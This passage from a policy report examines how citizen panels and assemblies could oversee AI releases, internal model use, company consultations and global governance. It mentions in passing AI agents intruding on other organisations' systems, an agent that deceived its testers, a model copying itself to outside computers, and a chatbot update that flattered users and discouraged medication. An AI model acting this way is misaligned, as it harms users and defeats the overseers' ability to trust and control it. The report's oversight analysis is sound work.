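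Some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system for collecting such complaints, partly modelled on the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. If enough reports showed the same problem, the system's operator would act, for example by restoring the previous version of the model.

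A panel could specify in its verdict which pattern of reports would lead it to reopen the case. This would work well for bad medical advice, which users can recognise, but it would miss a computer intrusion whose victims never learned that an AI agent was responsible. Evaluators would therefore also have to keep testing the model.

### Which tasks suit citizens

An essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, questions how much of this work citizens should do. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks:

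- **Stating values.** Assemblies suit this well, because it concerns what a society wants and how much risk it will bear, and members can take their time.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it is urgent and requires expert knowledge, and because sharing the details could be dangerous.
- **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials should act, within bounds that an assembly has helped to set beforehand.
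- **Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.** Assemblies suit this too, because they can compare what officials did with norms the public accepts.

Approving a release, which is not on the list, combines a value judgment about how much risk is worth taking with a technical judgment about whether the tests show that the risk is low enough. Xiyue's reasoning implies that specialists should make the technical judgment, but the objections to citizen diagnosis are weaker here than in an emergency. The developer knows its planned release date months ahead, and panel members would weigh the conclusions of rival experts instead of investigating for themselves. Criminal juries already weigh DNA evidence this way, without running the tests themselves. The panel's vote adds little when the experts disagree about a method that few people understand.

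The essay cites the French climate convention as evidence that assemblies can apply values to a collective goal. But the convention's members also drafted detailed measures with lawyers' help, which suggests that citizens with enough time and staff can handle more technical work than the essay allows.

When a panel reviews past conduct, it cannot judge whether a company responded properly to an incident until specialists have established what happened, so it depends on their diagnosis. Hindsight can also bias its judgment. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those judging beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions, but most of those judging after a flood called the city negligent for not taking them. Telling participants about the bias made no significant difference.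 A review panel should therefore begin with the file as it stood on the day of the decision, before learning the outcome.

Xiyue's suggestion for emergencies is the most useful part of the essay for lawmakers. The SAFE AI Act, a forthcoming House bill, would give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more exact limit. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. An assembly could reasonably choose different figures, or add dangers the figures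 don't cover, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Keeping up with releases

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If releases continued at that rate and each review took four weeks, that company alone would occupy an average of about 2.3 panels (4 × 4 ÷ 7). With only two panels, the queue would grow by nearly four models a year, and a model submitted after a year would wait about seven weeks for its review to begin.

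At that pace Google would need about 30 reviews a year, and 24-member panels would require more than 700 people. Four weeks is already quick compared with the six to ten months the FDA normally allows for reviewing a drug. The table compares three ways to reduce the load, using invented but plausible assumptions.

| Arrangement | Average number of panels sitting for Google | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
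| Four-week review of every release | 2.3 | Needs over 700 new members a year |
| Review of large capability jumps only, assuming one release in four qualifies | 0.6 | A developer can divide a jump into small steps |
| Trained pool of 100, assuming reviews take two weeks | 1.1 | Each member sits for about 14 weeks a year |
| Rules set in advance, which officials apply | None for ordinary releases | The rules may not cover a new danger |

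Reviewing only large jumps in capability saves the most hearings without handing decisions to officials. But if a panel reviewed only gains of ten points or more on some test, a developer could release three models, each six points better than the last, and gain 18 points without a review. The regulator could prevent this by measuring every gain from the last model a panel approved. It would still need to watch for smaller changes that matter, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools.

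A standing pool would save time because members would already know what a safety case is. Frazier's constitution council, whose trained members serve two-year terms, is a ready template. However, 14 weeks a year for one company is a substantial part-time job, and other developers also release models. Long terms expose members to lobbying, but a second lottery shortly before each hearing would at least keep a developer from knowing which 24 people to lobby.

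Rules set in advance are the fastest option. Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. A citizen panel could decide how strict each level should be, and officials could then check an ordinary release in days. It is probably best to use such rules for most releases and have a panel from the trained pool decide only the cases the rules don't settle, including any in which the evaluators disagree.

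The law also has to specify what happens when a review runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which developers could release a model if CAISI, the government's testing centre, missed its deadline. That rule would reward a company for handing over its evidence slowly. If an unfinished review blocked release instead, a government could stop models by underfunding the reviewers. A fairer rule would pause the deadline while the company owes documents and otherwise guarantee a decision by a fixed date.

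Funding would limit how many releases a panel could review. According to Kornbluh, the testing centre has a yearly budget of roughly $10 million, while drug oversight costs the FDA $2.1 billion. Oregon's panels cost $100,000 to $150,000 per election cycle. If each AI review cost that much, 30 reviews would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, excluding the tests.

### Secret and hazardous evidence

A panel seldom needs the most dangerous details. It has to know whether a model gave a novice a workable plan for an attack, how much skill the novice needed and whether the safeguards would have stopped it, but it does not need to see the plan. According to Kornbluh, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that investigators posing as attackers had obtained workable plans for a bombing and a power-grid attack from four leading chatbots, each in less than 12 hours. That summary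 describes the danger without revealing the plans.

But whoever writes the summary could leave out the awkward parts. The opposing expert should read the full results under security clearance and either sign the summary or attach an objection. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case freely with that person. An opposing expert would have the same difficulty explaining an objection to the panel, so a judge should settle disputes over what the expert may say.

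Some evidence may be hard to summarize, such as the log of an AI agent that deceived its testers. The panel could read it in a closed session, on paper or on computers with no outside connection. American federal juries can see classified evidence without security clearance, so a law could let panel members do the same. But the panel should never see details such as a method for making a pathogen, because leaking them could do far more harm than leaking most courtroom secrets. Trade secrets are less dangerous, and a confidentiality agreement with penalties would usually be enough to protect them.

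A standing pool would make clearance more practical, because officials could vet members once for a two-year term instead of delaying every case. But vetting can exclude people for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so clearance should be required only for the few sessions that need it. The open record in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* would also need limits. The panel could publish its vote and reasons immediately and release evidence about a security flaw after engineers had fixed it.

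### Models used inside the company

A release panel would act too late to prevent some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. An AI agent under test can also reach outside computers before the public has heard of it. Hendrix reports that agents operated by three AI companies intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026.

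The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not close this gap. MIRI, a research institute that fears advanced AI could destroy humanity, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The House plan for checks before "broad internal use" goes further, although a company could argue for months about what "broad" means. A workable definition might depend on how many copies of the model are running, whether they can reach the internet and whether they can change the company's own training code.

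A citizen panel cannot approve every experiment, and some tests have to happen before anyone can write a safety case. The panel could instead set conditions for internal use, such as keeping an untested agent off the internet, and leave enforcement to on-site inspectors. Kelly's framework would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. A panel could later review whether the company and the examiners had followed the rules, which is the kind of work Xiyue thinks citizens do well.

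If a panel refused a release, the developer could still use the model internally to write code and design its successor, while outsiders would lose the chance to find its faults. The panel should therefore specify in any refusal which internal uses may continue and when the examiners must report back.

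## Public deliberations run by AI companies

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave. Each time, the company chose the subject and could ignore the answers. No company is known to have asked a panel of citizens whether to release a model.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they produced | Known change at the company | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
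| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Principles used to train a test model | One new principle for Claude, on disability rights | No |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods for gathering public views | A small team to work on public input | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of chatbot answers | Some edits to its rules for models | Not so far |
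| Meta's metaverse forum, 2022 | About 6,500 people in 32 countries | Survey answers before and after discussion | A muting tool | Yes, on other subjects |
| Meta's generative AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | 1,545 and 887 people in nine countries | Survey answers before and after discussion | None named | Yes, in 2025 with other companies |
| Anthropic's user interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Interviews about hopes and fears | None known | Not so far |

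### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for large groups to make decisions, let the public write a constitution for an AI model. The project used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

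The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but it included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In a pilot without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. A citizens' assembly would have briefed the other 42% instead of excluding them.

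The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. To find statements that both groups liked, the researchers multiplied the shares who agreed:

Consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

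A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The rule protects minorities, but it also lets a small group block a popular idea. If group A made up four-fifths of the voters and 98% of it agreed, while only 60% of group B did, the statement would have 90% support overall but score only 0.59.

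The rule also excluded statements on the hardest questions, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Members of an assembly could have discussed when each should take priority, but the Polis users never talked to one another, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched ideas in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings below come from people who compared the models' answers. Zero is the score of an existing Anthropic model.

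| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School maths test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference in harmlessness, whereas the paper reports a barely significant one. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point gap means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. The paper's table also labels the row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result if the label is correct.

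The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the other model, with the largest differences on disability and physical appearance. But none of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. On political questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans in every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, which may suit people who want an impartial chatbot.

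A constitution is also only one influence on a model. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses, because the training gave too much weight to avoiding harm. Engineers fixed this by changing the weighting, which no participant had voted on. The researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers, so an outside citizen body would struggle to turn its own principles into a working model.

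Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution in 2024 and credited this research. It has not published a second public constitution.

### OpenAI's grants and rankings

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave each of its ten teams $100,000 to build and test a way of consulting people about AI behaviour. The teams produced methods for OpenAI to consider, and the company set up a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024 to build on this work. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

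In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a smaller pilot that dealt more directly with dangerous AI, asking Americans which risks worried them most. Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, that the resulting list would inform the company's tests and its criteria for releasing models. This would have given the public some influence over releases, but OpenAI is not known to have linked any release decision to the list.

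The company's 2025 exercise concerned its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process:

1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and generated four answers to each.
2. Participants ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices.
3. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
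4. Researchers and AI models looked for disagreements between the two rankings and drafted changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as it seems to have done, random guessing would score 50%, so the result is a weaker endorsement of the Spec than it sounds. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

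The reviewers had sensible reasons for caution, since participants had judged each answer in isolation and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation on a huge scale. But OpenAI never showed participants the proposed changes or asked whether the reviewers' concerns altered their views. A panel that met for a second weekend could have considered the changes and the concerns.

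### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has come closest to holding public deliberations regularly. It ran a pilot forum on climate misinformation in 2022, then held one forum each autumn from 2023 to 2025. Participants study briefing materials, discuss the subject in online groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and question experts. They fill in the same survey before and after. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design the forums and publishes the results, so Meta cannot easily hide unfavorable findings.

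But attendance has fallen. About 6,500 people took part in the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality platform. Landemore writes that each of the two generative AI forums had more than 1,000 participants, but Meta reports 887 for the 2024 forum. The 2025 forum had 503, from India and the United States. A sample of 500 can still give a fair picture of opinion, but the decline makes it hard to see these forums as the start of a global institution.

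*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) announced that Meta would hold another forum in several more countries, and Meta did so in October 2024. Meta also promises to publish what each forum changes. The only example it lists is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds that followed the 2022 forum. It names no result from any of the AI forums.

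The choice of subjects may help explain this. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", and the 2025 forum asked where users saw the most value in agents. Both answers would be useful to a product team, but neither question was likely to produce an answer that would hurt the company much. Meta also requires a subject to affect a whole category of decisions rather than a single product, which would exclude the question of whether to release a particular dangerous model.

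The 2025 forum was meant to serve the whole industry. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) lists Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft as members. A shared forum could spread the burden of following public advice, so that no company loses ground to a rival by doing so. That advantage is limited while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list.

### Anthropic's interviews and its new constitution

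In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people answered within a week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it, and what scared them. Claude then sorted the answers. The survey included more people than any citizens' assembly could, but participants never heard one another's arguments or weighed a proposal.

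Anthropic also wanted to hear from people who don't use AI, so it commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, which would make it the company's first standing channel for public opinion, though respondents cannot use it to question the company.

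Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts but not from the public. *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" as well as several Claude models, so the group may have been larger than she suggests. Still, Anthropic is not known to have asked a representative group of citizens about the text, although it had shown in 2023 that this was possible.

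A practical reason may be that the 2023 method produced a list of short principles, while Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that explains the company's intentions and reasons at length. Thousands of votes on separate sentences would not produce a coherent explanation, but a panel of 50 could read a draft, hear from its authors and critics, and propose amendments to the disputed passages. Anthropic could convene such a panel for the next revision without changing how it trains Claude.

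### Facebook's user vote and the Oversight Board

Two older experiments at Meta gave outsiders actual power. In 2009 the company, then called Facebook, let its users vote on changes to its main policies, but the result was binding only if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a package of changes that included abolishing the vote. Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, and the company adopted the changes.

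Frazier blames low turnout for the failure of Facebook's user vote, but the threshold of 300 million voters was also unrealistic. Few people will study a privacy policy to cast one vote among a billion. Choosing a small panel by lottery avoids this problem because each member has a real chance of affecting the result, and organisers can pay members for their time. Facebook could have let a few hundred randomly chosen users decide.

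Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is much better protected from the company that created it. Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot amend the Board's charter alone, and it can refuse a ruling on a post only if obeying would break the law. In January 2021, the Board overturned Facebook's decision in four of its first five rulings.

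The main problem with Meta's Oversight Board is its limited remit. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board, which could only criticise the changes afterwards. A similar board at an AI company might rule on whether a chatbot should have refused a user's request but have no say in when executives train a more dangerous model.

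The Board also hears very few cases. It had received over a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions that year. Frazier thinks it often picks cases that are in the news. He also criticises its members, who are elite lawyers, former policymakers and civil society leaders, for having no direct connection to users. Adding members chosen by lottery would address that criticism, but the Board would still rule on one post at a time.

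### Participation as publicity

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation consults the public mainly to look democratic. Companies have used these exercises to present themselves well. Social Media Today reports that Meta's highlights from its 2023 forum began with the finding that most participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes people whom AI had helped, but also a technical support specialist whose employer wanted to replace them with AI. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* uses the interviews to introduce cheerful stories, such as one about a lawyer in India who has begun reading *Hamlet*.

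Some of the doubts come from people who ran the exercises. While at Meta, Kris Rose told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using public input was "very real", but he has since become more sceptical about the early experiments. Siu, who helps lead the Stanford lab behind Meta's forums, writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". Huang and colleagues warn that their own work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are governed.

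However, the desire for publicity does not fully explain these exercises. A company that only wanted good headlines would be unlikely to publish a survey in which 15% of people trusted it and its competitors. Anthropic also released the raw data from its constitution experiment and listed its own mistakes. A better test of a company's motives is whether it asks the public a question whose answer could delay a product, and then follows the answer. No company is known to have done this in any of the exercises in the table.

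The best argument for letting companies consult the public is that they can reach people faster than any government can. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, while Gemini had more than 900 million and Meta AI about a billion. No state or international body has a comparable way to ask people around the world the same question in the same week. She wants companies to use that reach for a quick global consultation, followed by slower deliberation by citizens.

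Consulting users inside a chatbot is fast, which is useful when companies release new models every few weeks, but users are a biased sample of the public. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Such a consultation would therefore tend to understate public concern, even if many more users took part.

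The company's own model might add a second bias when it summarises the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests using several models to challenge one another, though a few companies would still control them all. It would be safer to let the companies send the invitations and have an independent secretariat run everything else. The secretariat could recruit non-users by post or telephone, and have people check a random sample of the AI summaries against the original answers.

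### Turning consultation into oversight

A fixed calendar would be the easiest improvement. Meta has held three autumn forums, so annual meetings are feasible, but the company can skip the next one. An AI company could instead promise that no major revision of its model constitution will take effect until a panel has reported on the draft. The panel should also meet at least once a year, so that the company cannot avoid it by leaving the constitution unchanged, and a majority of members should be able to call an extra meeting after a serious incident.

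Control of the agenda matters more, because a company will naturally ask about tone, personalisation and other things it is willing to change. If members could choose half of the subjects, they might ask why the company had shortened its safety tests or whether it should keep training a model that had deceived its evaluators. The company would keep the other half for questions on which it needs advice. An independent secretariat would have to write the final wording, because the company could otherwise weaken the members' questions by phrasing them vaguely.

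Meta already has a duty to reply publicly to the Oversight Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, and OpenAI sorted its proposed changes into those it adopted, postponed and rejected. A company should likewise reply publicly to each of a citizen panel's recommendations, say whether it will adopt, postpone or reject it, and then hold a meeting on the reasons, as in Ostbelgien. Sixty days is too long for an urgent safety question, since a company might release two or three models in that time. Two weeks would be reasonable, with the contested decision on hold until the company replies.

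Members would also need to see evidence from inside the company. OpenAI's participants judged sample answers, while its reviewers could consider safety policies and plans for future products. People without that information will sometimes give bad advice, and the company can then overrule them on the grounds that they were uninformed. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could answer a panel's questions directly and tell it when the company had withheld something relevant. They would have to report to the panel's secretariat for this work, since the company could otherwise limit what they told members.

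These rights offer little protection if the company can cancel them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and critics expect this to test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help to choose its directors. But when it introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent. If a citizen panel depended on a similar arrangement, shareholders might abolish it after it made an expensive recommendation.

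A company could make the panel harder to abolish by signing a long contract with an independent foundation, which could sue if the company withheld evidence or refused to reply. The Oversight Board shows that a large technology company will accept a similar arrangement. It also shows that the contract must define the panel's scope broadly and bar the company from moving decisions elsewhere to avoid review. Otherwise the company could keep its most important decisions from the panel, even if the panel had a permanent charter and a secure budget.

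Even a well-drafted contract would bind only the company that signed it. A government could solve this by making such a panel a condition of a licence to train frontier models. Legislators could still copy any of the companies' methods that had already worked with thousands of people, but they would have to add the power to compel an answer.

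## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI

A government can require a citizen panel as a condition of a licence only for companies it can regulate, but the effects of AI cross borders. Several proposals would therefore bring together people from around the world. Nobody is known to have convened a global citizens' assembly on AI, although organisers have twice recruited one on climate.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for a global citizens' assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. The month before, as Landemore and colleagues recount, Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Marcus also wanted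 scientists to have early access to new models.

Landemore has since said that the three authors wanted in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. Starting locally would give the global assembly something to work from, but the process would take years.

### Five ways to consult the world

In 2024, Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI, published a report with five options for global deliberation. The table lists these options with the closest real exercise to each.

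| Option | How it could work | Closest exercise so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | A panel follows a summit or reads a report, questions experts and responds | UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 |
| Independent global assembly | 300 to 1,000 people chosen by lottery deliberate on AI | Global Assembly on climate, 2021, with 100 members |
| Distributed dialogues | Local groups discuss the same questions, and organisers combine the results | School discussions of generative AI in England, 2025 |
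| Online collective intelligence | Large numbers of people comment and vote through software | Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 |
| AI as a topic in other deliberations | An assembly that already exists adds AI to its agenda | None known on frontier AI |

The school discussions had the clearest result. Davies (2026) reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that teachers used a common toolkit to gather views from more than 1,000 students over six weeks. The students stressed their relationships with teachers, and the Department for Education changed its standards for generative AI in schools. Davies works for Connected by Data, which helped run the project, so this is not an outside evaluation. Still, the department had commissioned the discussions and controlled the standards, so it could act on the students' views.

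An independent global assembly has no such sponsor. The 2024 report recognised that the assembly would have to connect with bodies that have power over AI, which are mostly national governments and companies. These bodies did not ask for an assembly, and many would expect to lose something by listening to it.

An assembly that matched the world's population would give little representation to the places best able to enforce its conclusions, almost regardless of its size. With 300 seats, each would represent about 27 million people. China would have about 52 seats and the United States about 13. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML builds machines for making them, would each average less than one seat.

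An assembly of 1,000 members instead of 300 would give the Netherlands about two seats and reduce the margin of error on an evenly split question from 5.7 percentage points to 3.1. But if members met in groups of ten, it would need 100 facilitators instead of 30, and it would need interpreters for many more languages. Three hundred members are probably enough for a body that can only advise.

### One Project's Global AI Assembly

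GAIA, short for Global AI Assembly, would have its own machinery for turning citizens' conclusions into rules. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* divides the work in this way:

1. Citizens' assemblies decide what AI should be for, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth it creates.
2. A technical body staffed by experts turns those goals and red lines into standards. It answers to the assemblies.
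3. Governments and other institutions enforce the standards.

States that control the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to developers who broke the rules. Regulators could use laws such as the EU's AI Act, and public shareholdings would give citizens' representatives votes inside the companies. Taxes, lawsuits and local agreements on data centres would put further pressure on developers. City and regional assemblies would handle local questions, such as whether to allow a new data centre.

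One Project models the technical body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and publishes safety standards. But the IAEA answers to its member governments, and its safety standards do not generally bind them. Its inspectors may enter a country's nuclear sites under an agreement that the country's government has signed. GAIA would need similar agreements before its standards applied to anyone, so governments would have to consent to being overruled by citizens chosen by lottery. That would be new in international law, and One Project does not explain why a government would sign.

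The division of labour is otherwise sensible, since citizens would not have to decide how to test a model. One Project compares them to a Congress that sets military policy without approving each mission. It also says that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. A trained assembly might do so on a narrow question, but France's climate convention took about nine months, and a global assembly would first have to recruit members on six continents.

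GAIA's other duties would create a conflict of interest, however. One Project wants GAIA to convene the assemblies, hold the public's shares in AI companies and administer the money from those shares. Suppose GAIA owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 5% would cost GAIA's fund $5 billion, which it might have promised to schools or clinics. Separate institutions should therefore make the rules and hold the shares. The public may not get these shares soon, since One Project thinks governments are most likely to acquire them as a condition of rescuing a company in a crisis.

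The general idea has some public support. One Project cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules, with similar figures for Trump and Biden voters. But it is easy to agree to panels "helping", and the figure doesn't show how many Americans would accept a rule from an assembly in which 96% of the members were from other countries.

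### Whether GAIA could work without China

The usual argument against slowing AI development in the United States is that China would then win. One Project replies that GAIA needs only the democratic states that control the chip supply, and that the IAEA did not need Soviet agreement on every point either. The comparison is misleading because the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA and shared the United States' interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

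The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) uses it to argue that voluntary pledges are not enough, because a company that stops first falls behind its rivals. In Tang's account, investors forced managers to switch refrigerants only once the treaty had set an end date. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. In 1990 its members agreed to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China joined the next year.

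GAIA's members could copy this by offering chips and joint safety research to countries that accepted the rules. But refrigerator makers could switch to substitutes, and no military expected the old chemicals to help it win a war. Governments see AI as a possible source of military advantage, so the inducements would have to be much larger.

Without China, GAIA would probably have limited time to work. Suppose developers in its member states were nine months ahead of China's and slowed to half speed. If China's developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in 18 months. If a chip shortage held them to three-quarters speed, they would need three years. The figures are invented, but they show that chip controls can give GAIA more time for negotiations with China, though they do not replace those negotiations.

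The United States is a more immediate obstacle. One Project counts it among the states that would cooperate, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown. GAIA might manage without China for a few years, but it could do very little about American companies without the US government. Taiwan would also need a special arrangement, because it belongs to neither the United Nations nor the IAEA. This should be possible, since IAEA inspectors already work there under a separate agreement.

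### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore proposed a faster plan in August 2026, when she no longer thought it safe to assume that there were years to spare. It would produce a "global constitution" for AI, an idea that she credits to Michiel Bakker, a co-author of a forecast about Europe and AI. Three tiers would follow one another:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what the technology should do and never do. Several models combine the answers into an interim draft within months.
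2. Participants from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The draft comes early in the process, so there would be one even if the process stopped after a few months. The first tier would also report results by region. Landemore expects Western participants to care more about individual privacy, and African and Indian participants to put more weight on economic development and national control of data. A draft that recorded any such differences would be more useful to the final assembly than one that gave only an average across regions.

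She concedes that a document based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That is true, but American women waited more than 130 years after the US constitution took effect for a national right to vote. People excluded from the AI draft should not have to depend on later generations to correct it. The document could expire after two years unless people in the later tiers had approved it.

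The companies would run the first tier, and Landemore appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. She asks governments for official status, money and a promise to act on the results. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own it. No company or government is known to have agreed, and neither is the United Nations.

Landemore compares the finished constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court could enforce but which gained authority over decades. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the binding treaties based on it took effect 28 years later, in 1976. An AI constitution that followed the same timetable would become law in the 2050s.

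Landemore also expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research, favourable deals on computing power and chips, and diplomatic goodwill. Those penalties could work much sooner than moral pressure. But governments would have to impose them, and a government willing to withhold chips over a citizens' document would already have accepted most of what she wants.

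### The AI race as a stag hunt

The following month, Landemore and Tang addressed why the leading companies and countries do not slow down together. They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Fear of China is the companies' main argument against binding rules, so ending the race with China would remove their best excuse for racing one another. They would still compete for customers and investors.

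Both races resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed everyone for days, only if all of them stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay.

In the table, two sides choose whether to slow down or race. The scores are invented, with A's first.

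| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow down, A does best by slowing down too, because 4 is more than 3. If A expects B to race, A should race. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A therefore races when *p* is 50% and slows down when *p* is 90%, although only its opinion of B has changed.

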